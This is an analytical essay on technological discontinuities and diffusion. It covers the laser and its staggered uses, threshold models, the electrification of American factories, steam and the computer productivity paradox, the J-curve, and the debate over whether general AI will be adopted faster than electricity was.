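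Hardly anyone was waiting for the laser, and people reportedly called it "a solution in search of a problem". AI Impacts' *Historic trends in light intensity* quotes Charles Townes, one of the physicists behind the laser, asking why nobody had invented it by about 1930, when the necessary physics was already known. *Physical Review Letters* rejected Maiman's report on the laser because an editor thought it was more of the same work Maiman had just published.

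It turned out to be a solution to a good many problems, but at very different times:

| Use | Date | What it needed |
|---|---|---|
| Eye surgery | 1961 | A short pulse on a tiny spot; total power could be low |
| Industrial drilling | 1965 | Enough energy to vaporise hard materials, pulse after pulse |
| Barcode scanning | 1974 | A cheap, steady beam, a product code that manufacturers shared, and computers in shops |
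| Optical discs | 1978 for video, 1982 for music | A cheap laser that lasted for years in a living room, and for music, chips to decode the signal |
| Optical fibre | Late 1970s; across the Atlantic in 1988 | A tiny laser that ran continuously at room temperature, and very clear glass |

These uses depended on different properties of the light. According to the Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2025), some medical and scientific work needs light of a specific wavelength, while cutting and welding rely on a laser beam's ability to concentrate its energy on a small spot. A laser's peak power also differs from the total energy it delivers. A 10-petawatt laser has about a thousand times the power of all the world's electrical generators, but if its pulse lasted 20 millionths of a billionth of a second, it would deliver only 200 joules, about what a 60-watt bulb uses in three seconds. A record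 in one of these properties could therefore leave most uses of lasers unchanged.

Several uses of the laser also had to wait for advances in complementary technologies. Barcode scanners and music players needed cheap electronics, which descended from the transistor. Communications needed clearer glass, because early optical fibre absorbed so much light that a signal could not get far. Researchers did not overcome this problem until 1970, ten years after the first laser.

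### What happened to light and telecommunications

Light intensity, the power that reaches each square centimetre, is the most obvious place to look for a jump. AI Impacts estimates that the record grew by only about 0.4% a year from 424 BC, when people were focusing sunlight with burning glasses, until 1943. To photograph explosions, Manhattan Project scientists then made very bright flashes by surrounding explosives with argon gas, which the shock heated to about 25,000 kelvin. Arc lamps and other bright sources of the time reached 4,000 or 5,000 kelvin. The power a hot object radiates per unit of surface area rises with the fourth power of its temperature, so an object five times as hot radiates 625 times as much.

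The argon flash was roughly 1,000 years ahead of trend. Grace does not count this jump as robust, because the earlier data were too sparse to establish the trend. Over the next 65 years, light intensity grew by an average of about 90% a year, mostly because of lasers. The best lasers now produce light about ten thousand trillion times as intense as the argon flash.

The laser does not count as a discontinuity of even ten years, but this result depends heavily on which earlier trend it is compared with. The arc lamp of 1936 and the argon flash were both far above the ancient trend, so AI Impacts assumed that a new, faster trend had begun in 1936 and compared the laser with that. The new trend rests on only two records, seven years apart, and the laser would have looked much further ahead against the old rate. Under either comparison, the laser's main effect was to make the record rise faster.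 For the first fifteen years, the record doubled every four months by one of AI Impacts' estimates, or every six months by another.

In telecommunications, engineers commonly multiply the number of bits a line carries per second by the distance a signal can travel before equipment has to boost it. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020) finds no jump of ten years in this measure from 1840 to 2015, although the period includes the telegraph, the telephone and optical fibre. The figures for the best copper cable of 1975 and the first commercial fibre system show how little changed at first:

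*coaxial cable: 274 million bits per second × 1 kilometre = 274 million*

*optical fibre: 45 million bits per second × 10 kilometres = 450 million*

The fibre carried a sixth as much information per second as the copper cable, but ten times as far, so its speed multiplied by distance was 1.6 times higher. That measure had been growing by about 11% a year, so the gain equalled about five years of progress, and some of those years had already passed since the copper cable entered service. Lasers had been improving for well over a decade by then, but the first fibre system was only slightly better than what it replaced.

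AI Impacts gets a 27-year jump if it assumes exponential growth and uses a published chart that leaves out most small improvements. It prefers a double exponential, in which the percentage growth rate itself rises by a steady percentage. That curve fits the whole period well and leaves no jump. Since January 2023 the group has warned that its page contains uncorrected errors, but it doesn't expect them to change the conclusion.

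The total capacity of cables across the Atlantic had no ten-year jump either. It grew unusually fast from 1996 to 2001 and then stagnated for about fifteen years. AI Impacts tentatively attributes this pattern to heavy investment during the dot-com boom. In that case, how much companies were willing to spend seems to have mattered more than when a better laser became available.

### Why the uses arrived one at a time

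Each use of a technology has its own threshold, the level of power, cost, lifetime or reliability the technology must reach before it is useful for that purpose. A device can therefore improve at a steady rate and still enter different fields decades apart.

Suppose a device gets ten times better every decade. One use needs only the performance of the first version, another needs ten times as much, and a third needs 1,000 times as much. For each use, the wait is:

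*years until the device is good enough = 10 × log₁₀(performance needed ÷ performance of the first version)*

The device enters the three uses in years 0, 10 and 30. Someone who followed only the third use would not see the device for 30 years and might then call it a sudden breakthrough.

If an inventor makes the device 100 times better overnight in year 5, the equivalent of twenty years of progress, its performance rises from about 3 times that of the first version to about 316 times. It enters the second use at once, five years early, but does not enter the third until year 10. The jump shortens the gap between the two uses from twenty years to five. To enter both on the same day in year 5, the device would have had to improve about 316-fold.

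The thresholds can also move, because older technologies keep improving. Koomey and colleagues' figures show that tube computers were getting more efficient very quickly just before transistors replaced them. If the older technology in our example gets three times better every decade, the second use comes after 19 years and the third after 57. This competition spreads the uses further apart in time, and a newcomer may be only slightly better than its rivals when it overtakes them.

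A missing complement makes the step larger instead. Suppose the device is good enough for the second use in year 10, but another necessary part is not ready until year 18. By then the device is 63 times as good as the first version, over six times what the use requires, and all of this surplus may count at once. Aeroplanes entered the record of Atlantic crossing speeds in much this way, after years of getting faster without the range to cross. With optical fibre, the surplus was small, because the glass and the tiny lasers it needed were still poor when companies began to install them.

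Portable computers are a good example of a threshold that people reached through steady improvement. A laptop can only calculate as much as its battery allows, and batteries have improved much more slowly than chips. Koomey and colleagues find that calculations per kilowatt-hour doubled about every 1.6 years from 1946 to 2009, and argue that this made mobile devices possible. Laptops outsold desktop computers for the first time in 2009, more than sixty years after the first transistor.

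### Poor first versions and rapid improvement

Korzekwa (2022) argues in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* that new technologies usually start out bad and then improve quickly. This would help explain why one technology comes into different uses at different times. The first laser's spot of light was too dim to photograph for publication. The first ship to cross the Atlantic under steam was slower than a fast sailing ship, and the first apparatus for purifying penicillin did not make enough to save the first patient.

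Korzekwa argues that the easiest way to make something work at all is to ignore most of what would make it useful. Maiman won the race to build a laser partly because his competitors were attempting more practical designs, which were harder to get right. Once a crude version exists, many easy improvements remain. Sailing ships took about 300 years to double their average speed across the Atlantic, while steamships took about 50 years and aircraft doubled theirs twice in less than 40.

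He also notices that progress often speeds up before the famous invention arrives. Arc lamps and argon flashes had already made light far more intense by 1960, which is one reason the laser did not count as a jump. Experts tend to disagree about which approach will work until someone succeeds. Few of the researchers trying to build a laser expected the winning design to work.

Nuclear weapons are the clearest exception to the rule that first versions perform poorly. The materials were extremely scarce, and the United States wanted a usable weapon quickly and in secret, so its scientists solved many practical problems before they tested anything. Korzekwa infers that the first version of an important AI capability could also be dangerous if, for example, a government spent billions on it. Otherwise, he expects new capabilities to appear first in fairly poor systems and then improve very quickly.

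One objection to such patterns is that they depend on which measure and period the researcher chooses. In Korzekwa's example, telecommunications performance doubled every six years before optical fibre and every two years afterwards. But he acknowledges that a double exponential also fits the whole series, and on that curve fibre did not change the trend. He also says light intensity doubled about every ten years from 1800 to 1945 and every six months after the laser, a twentyfold speed-up. If we start in 424 BC instead, the earlier doubling time is about 170 years and the speed-up is well over 300-fold. It is also often unclear which version of a technology came first. If we date the transistor from the first one used in a product, it looks less useless at the start.

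A researcher who is free to choose the measure could find either a smooth curve or a jump behind almost any invention. I would put more weight on measures that people cared about at the time, such as the cost of computing, than on measures chosen afterwards because they looked dramatic. Another way to avoid the problem is to reason from the underlying physics. Townes expected a laser to "at least get a lot of power", which he could have worked out with simple calculations. But such calculations are of little help in predicting when a laser will be cheap enough for a supermarket.

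Korzekwa thinks there is about a 50% chance that at least one of his patterns is mostly wrong, and most of his examples come from technologies that people had already nominated as possible jumps. He also counts computer hardware as an obvious counterexample to the pattern of faster progress after a major invention, which is consistent with Nordhaus' results for the transistor. The most reliable pattern is probably that inventions perform poorly at first, and it is enough to explain why uses with low thresholds come first.

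### Deep learning reached one field at a time

Deep learning was a general method well before anyone had a general model, and in those years it reached different fields at different times, much as the laser had. Speech recognition was among the first fields it changed. In 2011 researchers at Microsoft reported that a deep network made about a third fewer errors than earlier methods in transcribing telephone conversations, and in 2012 Google began using neural networks for voice search on Android phones. AlexNet won the image-recognition contest the same year. Google Translate did not start switching to neural networks until 2016. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 made its breakthrough in predicting the shape a protein's chain of amino acids folds into.

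Each field needed different data. Image recognition needed a large collection of labelled photographs, translation needed millions of sentences in two languages, and protein structure prediction needed public databases that biologists had spent decades filling. The method was also changing during those years. From 2014, researchers developed attention for translation, which lets a network give more weight to some parts of its input than others. Attention later became an important part of AlphaFold 2.

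Image recognition is the only one of these fields that AI Impacts checked, and it found no jump of ten years there. This doesn't show that progress in the other three was smooth. The dates show that one general method transformed all four fields in about nine years, with a specially trained system for each. This was much faster than the laser, but the four changes were still separate events.

### One release, many thresholds

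Unlike the transistor, the laser and the deep learning of the 2010s, a general model can be tried on many tasks without anyone first designing a new product for each one. When a company releases a better model, anyone with access can try it on translation, programming or legal questions the same day. Engineers had to design a new radio before a better transistor could improve radios.

The thresholds are still there, though. A first draft of an advertisement is useful even if the model fails half the time, because somebody can simply ask for another. A system that pays invoices without supervision has to be right nearly every time. METR's curve, which relates a model's chance of success to the length of a task, gives a rough idea of how far apart such uses could be. Suppose a model can do tasks of a given length half the time, and tasks a fifth as long 80% of the time. If the curve keeps its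 shape, and time horizons double every 131 days, the model's successors will reach higher reliability on tasks of the original length after these delays:

| Reliability the job needs | Doublings of the time horizon | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | None |
| 80% | 2.3 | 10 months |
| 99% | 7.7 | 2.8 years |
| 99.9% | 11.6 | 4.2 years |

The last two rows are very uncertain because they extend the curve well beyond the range that is easy to test. But the pattern is the same as for the device that improves tenfold every decade, with a single model replacing the device and reliability replacing power. Jobs of the same length, using the same model, could become practical years apart.

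If a company then released a model two years ahead of trend, its time horizon would be 5.6 doublings longer than expected. Jobs that need 80% reliability would become practical on the same day as those that need 50%. Jobs that need 99% would still be about nine months away, and those that need 99.9% more than two years away. A large jump would make many uses practical at once, but a model would have to be over four years ahead of trend to do this for all of these jobs.

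A model can be useful at a lower success rate when its answers are easy to check. If software can check whether an answer is right, a model that succeeds 80% of the time can make three attempts, and at least one will be right 99.2% of the time if the attempts are independent. In practice a model tends to repeat its mistakes, so the gain is smaller. Programming and mathematics still have an advantage over work in which errors are hard to spot, much as eye surgery was an easier first use for the laser than a telephone network.

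For capability trends, unlike some others, the common release date matters more than the differing thresholds. Tests record partial success, so a score can rise from 30% to 60% even if neither figure would satisfy an employer. A release that improved an ability many tests depend on would therefore raise many scores on the same day, and the slow, separate arrivals of the transistor and the laser are weak evidence against such a simultaneous rise. The gains would still have to extend across abilities, though, and OpenAI's first reasoning model improved much more at mathematics than at recalling facts.

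For trends in what people can rely on AI to do, thresholds matter more, and the older technologies are a better guide. These trends would jump together only if one release improved reliability by more than the difference between what the least and most demanding uses require. In the 2010s, each field had to wait for its own AI system and for that system to become reliable enough. General models have removed much of the wait for a separate system, so the uses should arrive closer together than they did for the laser, but probably not all at once.

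## Why electricity, steam and computers took decades to pay off

A technology can be ready for a job long before most people use it. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) reports that an American manufacturer probably first drove machinery with an electric motor in 1883. Motors did not provide half of the country's factory power until the 1910s, and the large rise in manufacturing productivity came only in the 1920s. Steam took even longer to make much difference to the British economy. People who expect AI to change the economy slowly often cite these precedents, because many economists regard AI as a general-purpose technology, like steam and electricity.

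### How core inventions and their uses depend on each other

Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg set out the theory of general-purpose technologies in *General Purpose Technologies: "Engines of Growth"?* (1995). They define such a technology as one that is widely used, has room to improve, and has "innovational complementarities", meaning that each improvement in it makes research more productive in the fields that use it. In *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, David and Wright (2003) quote Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's example of the electric motor, which cut factories' energy bills and also let engineers design more efficient factories.

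In *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) use the light bulb to show why this last feature matters. Better light made people more productive as bulbs spread, but the direct gains stopped once every workplace had them. Electricity, by contrast, kept leading to new products and processes, so its gains came in overlapping waves.

Motor makers also depend on toolmakers, because better motor-driven lathes and looms make it more profitable to improve the motors. As a result, each may wait for the other. Suppose a motor maker and a toolmaker would each have to spend 10 on development. Each earns 15 if both go ahead, but a company that goes ahead alone earns only 5 and loses money.

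Bresnahan and Trajtenberg describe a similar problem among the users. Each industry that adopts the technology enlarges the market for it, which pays for improvements that help every other industry. In their model, industries ignore this benefit to others, so innovation is too little and comes too late. But once both the technology's makers and its users are investing, each advance encourages the next, and a slow start can turn into rapid growth. Adoption can therefore affect capability, because having more users attracts more work on the technology itself.

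### Three ways to run a factory on electricity

Before electricity, a factory usually had one steam engine or water wheel. It turned iron or steel shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion to shorter shafts and then to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. According to Devine, the whole network turned from morning to night, no matter how few machines were in use. In many factories, turning the shafts took between a third and three quarters of the engine's power. If the engine broke down, the entire factory could stop.

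The first electric factories kept nearly all of this and replaced only the engine. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, a visitor in 1895 found a single motor in the basement driving 1,200 looms through belts and shafts. The electricity came from a dam upriver. Manufacturers then valued electricity mostly as a way to bring power from somewhere else.

In the next arrangement, called group drive, each motor turned a short shaft for a group of machines. General Electric's works at Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors in the early 1890s, each turning an average of about 120 feet of shafting. Group drive let managers stop one department without stopping the others and put machines that did related work in the same shop. Factories that switched typically used 20 to 25% less coal.

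Finally, in unit drive, engineers put a motor on every machine and removed the shafts, so a breakdown stopped only one machine. They could arrange the machines in the order of the work, run cranes through the space where the belts had been, and put up lighter buildings because the roof no longer had to carry heavy shafting. David and Wright add that unit drive made possible single-storey factories in which materials moved quickly from one end to the other.

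Energy savings were a small part of the benefit of electric drive. Fuel for generating electricity made up between about 0.5% and 3% of a product's total cost, so using a quarter less of it would have saved at most 0.75% of that cost. A 1901 review found that factories with electric drive often got 20 or 30% more output from the same floor space, machines and workers. These figures came from manufacturers who had already chosen electricity, so they may not have been typical, but even a much smaller gain in output would have mattered more than the savings on fuel.

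The table gives each source's share of the power capacity that drove American factory machinery. It uses horsepower figures from Devine's *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing*. Water power, internal combustion engines and steam turbines made up the rest.

| Year | Electric motors | Steam engines |
|---|---|---|
| 1889 | 0.3% | 78% |
| 1899 | 5% | 81% |
| 1909 | 25% | 65% |
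| 1919 | 53% | 39% |
| 1929 | 78% | 16% |
| 1939 | 86% | 8% |

The capacity of steam engines that drove machinery directly grew by half between 1899 and 1909, so manufacturers were still adding steam power a quarter of a century after factories first used electric motors. American homes were also slow to adopt electricity, and only about 3% had electric light in 1899 (David 1990, *The Dynamo and the Computer*).

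### Why manufacturers waited

David and Wright attribute most of the delay to old factories that still worked. Suppose an existing steam-powered factory costs $80 to run for each unit it makes. A new electric factory would cost $60 per unit to run, plus $30 to repay its construction, or $90 in total. A company starting from nothing would choose electricity, because a new steam factory would also have $30 of construction to repay, for a total of $110. But the owner of the old factory has already paid for it and saves $10 per unit by keeping it. Electricity can therefore be the better technology for years while most existing factories have good reason not to switch. In 1962, one shoe factory in Maine was still using an electric motor to turn its old shafts.

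Electricity also had to become cheap and widely available. In 1909, factories generated their own electricity for 64% of their motor capacity. Ten years later, utilities supplied the electricity for 57% of it. The utilities had built larger power stations with steam turbines and connected them over wider areas. They had also largely escaped regulation by individual towns, which made it easier to raise money for regional networks. David and Wright say electrification gained real momentum only after the price of purchased power fell sharply between 1914 and 1917.

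The machines needed redesigning too. Toolmakers had always built them to be driven by belts, and by 1904 several of the largest lathe manufacturers had adapted only 30% of their products for individual motors. An engineer complained that year that the machines needed a complete redesign. In 1928 a textbook still described building the motor into the machine as only a trend.

Motors and machines influenced each other much as Bresnahan and Trajtenberg describe. Alternating-current motors were smaller, simpler and cheaper than the older type, but engineers could not easily vary their speed. In the 1900s manufacturers began to buy more specialised machines, which did one kind of work at nearly one speed, so the drawback mattered less. Devine can't tell whether the cheaper motors caused this specialisation or resulted from it.

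Electricity suppliers sometimes helped factories switch to electric motors. In 1905 the Detroit Edison Company offered to lend motors to manufacturers and provide the engineering work free of charge, because installing motors did not make a factory more productive unless somebody knew how to use them well. Even experts disagreed about how to do that, and as late as 1926 a General Electric engineer was recommending group drive, in which one motor powers several machines, for many purposes.

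### The productivity rise of the 1920s

Between 1919 and 1929, American manufacturing output rose by 64%, while hours worked fell by 5% and the capital that manufacturers used rose by only 8%. Output per hour increased by 72%, compared with 12% over the previous decade.

Growth in total factor productivity is the part of output growth that increases in labour and capital can't explain. David and Wright find that in American manufacturing it rose from 0.2% a year between 1909 and 1919 to 5.3% a year between 1919 and 1929. The rate rose in thirteen of the fourteen main groups of industries, as we would expect if all the industries were benefiting from the same technology.

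The rise is large enough to count as a discontinuity on AI Impacts' ten-year threshold, if we ignore the long gap between measurements. From 1879 to 1919, output per hour grew by about 1.6% a year. At that rate, a 72% increase would have taken 35 years. It took ten, so manufacturing was 25 years ahead of trend by 1929. But David and Wright's annual figures show a decade of faster growth rather than a single jump. A general-purpose technology can have little effect for a long time and then a large effect quite quickly.

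Electricity was probably not the only cause. After the First World War the United States ended mass immigration from Europe. Relative to prices, industrial wages were 50 to 70% higher in the 1920s than a decade earlier, so employers had more reason to reorganise work and keep experienced staff. Ford's moving assembly line was also spreading to other companies. David and Wright think electrification and the new labour market reinforced each other. They also suspect the war delayed investment, which left more catching up for the 1920s. Still, industries that electrified more tended to have larger gains in output per unit of capital, which is hard to explain if electricity did not matter.

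### Steam and the computer paradox

Nicholas Crafts, an economic historian, used growth accounting to estimate how much steam contributed to British growth. The basic calculation is:

*contribution to growth = (share of income earned by the technology's capital × growth in that capital per worker) + (share of the technology's sector in output × productivity growth in that sector)*

A technology can improve quickly and still add little to growth while it is a small part of the economy. For example, if income from steam engines was 1% of national income and their power per worker grew by 5% a year, the first part would add only 0.05 percentage points to annual growth.

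Crafts (2004), in *Steam as a general purpose technology*, finds that steam contributed little before 1830 and had its greatest effect about a hundred years after James Watt's engine. He thinks it fulfilled its potential only when high-pressure engines arrived after 1850. Devine says manufacturers who changed from water to steam kept the same shafts and belts and did not have to redesign their factories. Steam's delay therefore seems to have had a different cause from electricity's, with manufacturers waiting less for complements such as new factory layouts and more for a better engine.

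Computers seemed to repeat the pattern. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow said the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. David (1989) replied that people in 1900 could have said the same about electric dynamos, which generate current. He thought companies had not yet reorganised around computers, but he warned against taking the comparison too literally.

*The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective* (Crafts, 2001) compares steam in Britain with electricity and computing in the United States, and concludes that computing was already making a relatively large contribution to economic growth before 1995. Crafts suggests that the real puzzle is why economists had expected more from it so soon.

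David's comparison of computers with electricity was a better guide to the delay before the gains than to how long they would last. American productivity growth sped up in the second half of the 1990s, as the comparison would suggest, and in 2003 David and Wright saw signs that computing would bring a longer period of rapid growth. But growth slowed again from the mid-2000s, and Baily and colleagues describe the current era as one of modest productivity growth despite smartphones, cloud computing and mature machine learning.

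### The productivity J-curve

Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson argue in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021) that part of the delay comes from how economists measure output. A company that adopts a general-purpose technology also has to redesign its work, train its staff and write new procedures. This is an investment, but most of it does not appear in the statistics as output.

In a hypothetical economy, 100 workers each make one unit of goods a year. In years 2 and 3, ten of them stop making goods to redesign the workplace. Each worker-year of redesign reduces that year's output by one unit and raises output in every later year by 0.2 units.

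| Year | Workers making goods | Workers redesigning | Measured output | Change | Output including redesign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 100 | | 100 |
| 2 | 90 | 10 | 90 | −10% | 100 |
| 3 | 90 | 10 | 92 | +2% | 102 |
| 4 | 100 | 0 | 104 | +13% | 104 |

Measured productivity falls at first because the statistics count all 100 workers but not the redesign that ten of them are working on. In year 4 those ten return to making goods, and the better workplace adds four units. Nobody recorded the redesign as capital, so its contribution looks like unexplained productivity growth. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then climbs above its starting point, roughly in the shape of a J. If we count the redesign as output, productivity instead grows by about 2% in each of the last two years, without the fall in year 2 or the surge in year 4.

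Changes in the amount of hidden investment are the main source of distortion in measured productivity growth. If companies put a constant share of their effort into redesign, measured productivity would be too low, but its growth would be about right.

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson use companies' stock-market values to estimate these investments. If investors value a company at much more than its buildings and equipment are worth, the difference may reflect what it has spent on reorganising. The economists estimate that American total factor productivity at the end of 2017 would be 15.9% above the official level if it included the hidden investments related to computer hardware and software. But share prices also reflect market power and investors' optimism, so they are a rough guide.

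The J-curve can explain why a technology's gains are delayed, which is a good reason not to dismiss the technology because of disappointing early statistics. However, a technology that never pays off would look much the same at first, with companies spending heavily and productivity stagnating, so we can't use the J-curve to predict whether productivity will eventually rise.

### Doubts about the category

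Petra Moser and Tom Nicholas (2004) tested whether electricity fits the definition of a general-purpose technology by looking at patents from the 1920s and how often patents granted since the mid-1970s cited them. Patents in a general-purpose technology should have many citations from many different fields. Electrical patents were more original than others, drawing on a wider range of earlier work. But they had fewer later citations than patents in some other fields, and those citations came from a narrower range of technologies. Chemistry fitted the definition better on some of these measures.

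One reply is that patent citations are a poor measure of what made electricity important. Much of the gain came from arranging factory machines in a better order, which manufacturers do not usually patent. The patents also date from forty years after the first factory motors, when many of the basic inventions were already old. Even so, the result weakens the claim that electricity stands out for the inventions it prompted rather than for how widely people used it.

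Alexander Field doubts that economic historians need the category of general-purpose technologies. In *A Great Leap Forward* (2011), he argues that American productivity advanced across more of the economy in the 1930s than in the 1920s, when most of the gains were in manufacturing. He attributes the progress of the 1930s to many developments, including better roads and new chemicals, rather than to one great invention. The criteria for the category are also loose enough to include many technologies. Baily and colleagues list sixteen, including iron, writing, the three-masted sailing ship and lean production, a method of manufacturing with little waste. Another list that David and Wright discuss includes the laser.

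David and Wright support the concept but share this worry, saying that history may not have been long enough for so many separate revolutions. They suggest treating some entries as branches of others. The assembly line and automatic handling of materials, for example, could belong under electrification. This shortens the list, but it also gives historians a lot of freedom to decide what to credit to electricity.

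Cristiano Ristuccia and Solomos Solomou (2014) tested the theory's predictions about growth by comparing the use of electricity in manufacturing in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan. They found no general boost to productivity as electric power spread. On this evidence, the American experience of the 1920s was unusual.

David and Wright had earlier given a more favourable account of some of the same countries. In Britain, annual growth in manufacturing's total factor productivity rose from 0.6% before the First World War to 1.9% between 1924 and 1937. In Japan, it rose from 2.2% in the 1910s to 4.3% in the 1920s. They see no reason to expect the same technology to have an equally large effect everywhere, since the effect depends on wages, education and how companies treat their workers. This is plausible, but if both 1.9% in Britain and 5.3% in the United States fit the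 theory, we can't use it to make very precise predictions about the next technology.

Nobody disputes that electric motors took decades to replace steam engines, or that manufacturers had to rebuild their factories to get the most out of the motors. Critics have raised stronger objections to the growth theory, which claims that every general-purpose technology produces a long delay followed by a surge in growth.

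### What the delay implies about jumps

A technology can jump in capability and still be adopted slowly, and the electric motor may be an example. Before 1885, most motors had a capacity of less than one horsepower. That year Frank Sprague introduced the first reliable and efficient larger motors, and by late 1886 there were 250 of them in use, some as powerful as 15 horsepower. Without a longer record of motor sizes, we can't calculate how many years ahead of trend they were. But even if the jump was very large, motors still provided only 0.3% of factory power in 1889.

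Electricity's slow spread is evidence about how long AI may take to change the economy, not about how suddenly AI will improve. It is also less relevant to a laboratory that uses its own AI for research than to factories, offices and hospitals, which have buildings, staff and procedures to change.

The sample is also very small. Steam, electricity and computing are the three cases that economists have studied most closely, and all of them were slow. Suppose they were random draws from all general-purpose technologies, and we knew nothing else about how often such technologies are slow. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for small samples, would then put the chance that the next one is slow at:

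*(slow cases + 1) ÷ (all cases + 2) = (3 + 1) ÷ (3 + 2) = 80%*

Historians chose electricity, steam and computers because they turned out to be important. The sample leaves out inventions that looked just as promising and came to nothing, so we can't use it to estimate how likely a promising technology is to pay off. The three cases also aren't fully independent, because computers need electricity.

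The length of the delay also depends on the starting date. Historians tend to count from a famous early version, which may have worked too poorly or cost too much for most uses. Steam had its greatest effect about a century after Watt's engine but only a few decades after high-pressure engines arrived. Electricity took 36 years from the first factory motor to provide a little over half of factory power, but its share reached 78% just fifteen years after purchased power started to become much cheaper, in about 1914.

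## Whether AI's generality lets it spread faster than electricity did

American manufacturers could not get the most out of electric motors until they had cheap power, redesigned machines, new buildings and engineers who knew how to use them. People who expect AI to spread faster argue that a sufficiently general AI, unlike a motor, could help with its own adoption by writing the software, teaching its users and planning the reorganisation. Sceptics answer that much of the delay comes from habits, laws and physical work, so generality would shorten only part of it.

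### Why better models may not mean faster adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" that AI will spread slowly. They later explained in their newsletter of the same name that "normal" does not mean trivial. They compare AI with electricity and expect it to have profound effects, but only as people deploy it, which happens several slow steps after developers create it.

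*AI as Normal Technology* divides the process by which a technology spreads into four stages. Narayanan's slides about the essay give examples from software. Factories went through a similar process when they adopted electricity.

| Stage | Example from AI | Rough equivalent in electric factories |
|---|---|---|
| Methods and capabilities | Large language models | Reliable larger motors |
| Products and applications | A code editor with AI built in | A lathe designed for its own motor |
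| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | A motor turning the old shafts |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | A single-storey factory laid out in the order of the work |

Different things limit how fast each stage can go. Product developers have to turn something a model can often do into something customers can rely on. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, a guide to the essay, describes this gap between capability and reliability as a major barrier to useful AI agents. It adds that models can't easily learn a company's trade secrets or unwritten rules. Users then need time to change their habits. Organisations and governments are slower still, because they often have to agree on a change before anyone can make it. Narayanan and Kapoor's example is air traffic control, which still uses mid-twentieth-century technology although the drawbacks of not modernising are plain.

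Better models speed up the first stage and perhaps the second, but do much less for the other two. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore say that a new breakthrough should not make anyone more sceptical of their thesis, nor a disappointing model less sceptical. Their view is compatible with a jump in capability, but they deny that the economy would jump with it.

They also distinguish deployment from diffusion. A company can give hundreds of millions of people access to a new ability overnight, but they may not use it. Almost a year after ChatGPT added reasoning models, fewer than 1% of its users chose them on any given day. But use of reasoning rose dramatically when OpenAI released GPT-5 with software that picked a suitable model automatically. This partly weakens the thesis, because the obstacle was an awkward product and one update removed much of it.

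Their observation about bottlenecks is harder to answer. They repeatedly find that AI helps with parts of a job that earlier software had already made fast, so those parts were not holding the job up. They also argue that productivity gains in law can feed an arms race, because if both sides in a lawsuit can draft documents in half the time, they may file twice as many.

### A system that fits existing jobs

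The argument for faster adoption is that a general AI would require fewer changes to the workplace than electricity did. Factory owners didn't gain much from replacing steam engines with electric motors until they changed the factory around them. An AI that could do everything an office worker does on a computer would replace the worker, and it could use the same email, files and instructions and report to the same manager. Most of what it needs would already exist, because employers created it for people.

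*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, makes a version of this argument for present systems. The project is a forecasting group known for *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. Its paper responds to evidence from the original essay, in which Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed about fifty uses of software that makes decisions about people by predicting what will happen to them, such as whether a prisoner will reoffend. Most of these uses still relied on decades-old statistical methods, partly for safety reasons. For example, Epic's tool for predicting sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

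AI Futures Project thinks these examples involve an earlier kind of AI. To use a sepsis predictor, a hospital had to buy it, hire experts to connect it to the hospital's records, and train the staff. A doctor can use a language model by typing in a treatment plan and asking whether anything is missing, without needing a decision from the hospital. AI Futures Project argues that such a system is almost trivial to fit into existing work because it is so general, and in some ways so similar to a person, that people can consult it much as a lawyer might consult a paralegal.

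The two sides disagree about how often doctors use chatbots for clinical decisions. AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for this purpose. AI as Normal Technology cites an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, but often for tasks such as transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The surveys evidently measured different things, and a doctor who consults a chatbot once a month could count as a user in either.

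Even the higher figure concerns the use of AI for advice. AI Futures Project concedes that AI could not yet fully replace junior professionals, so the ease of asking a chatbot for advice is only indirect evidence for the worker-replacement argument. Unless a replacement is reliable at every necessary part of the job, someone else has to do the rest, and employers may have to redesign the job after all.

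Learning from experience raises a similar problem. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because engineers could not safely put unproven cars on busy roads, which slowed each round of learning. AI Futures Project replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and sees no reason why AI should always need more practice than people do. This is a fair reason not to treat two decades as a fixed limit. But a car that learned as quickly as a teenager would still have to satisfy regulators, and showing that serious accidents are rare would take a great many miles of driving.

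AI Futures Project replies more broadly that the boldest users determine the pace, not the most cautious ones. Its scenario depends mainly on AI laboratories, governments and armed forces, and it accepts that adoption will be harder in factories, particularly where they need robots and new equipment. The two sides are therefore partly describing different settings. AI could transform a laboratory's research while most hospitals and factories are still beginning to adopt it.

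### If machines could do every task

Economists have studied what would happen if AI eventually replaced workers everywhere. Normally, a country that keeps adding machines runs short of people to work with them, so each extra machine adds less output than the one before. If machines could do all the work, this limit would disappear, and the country could keep using its output to buy more machines, which would produce more output.

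A calculation shows what this could do to growth. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, assume that an economy invests 20% of its output, that equipment loses 5% of its value each year, and that all the equipment is initially worth two and a half years of output. One unit of equipment then produces 0.4 units of output a year:

*growth of equipment = (share invested × output per unit of equipment) − depreciation*

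*(20% × 0.4) − 5% = 3% a year*

That is an ordinary growth rate, so replacing every worker is not enough to make growth explode if the machines never improve. If the machines become twice as productive, the rate rises to 11%, and if their productivity doubles again, it rises to 27%. The most dramatic forecasts therefore depend on both complete automation and machines that keep improving.

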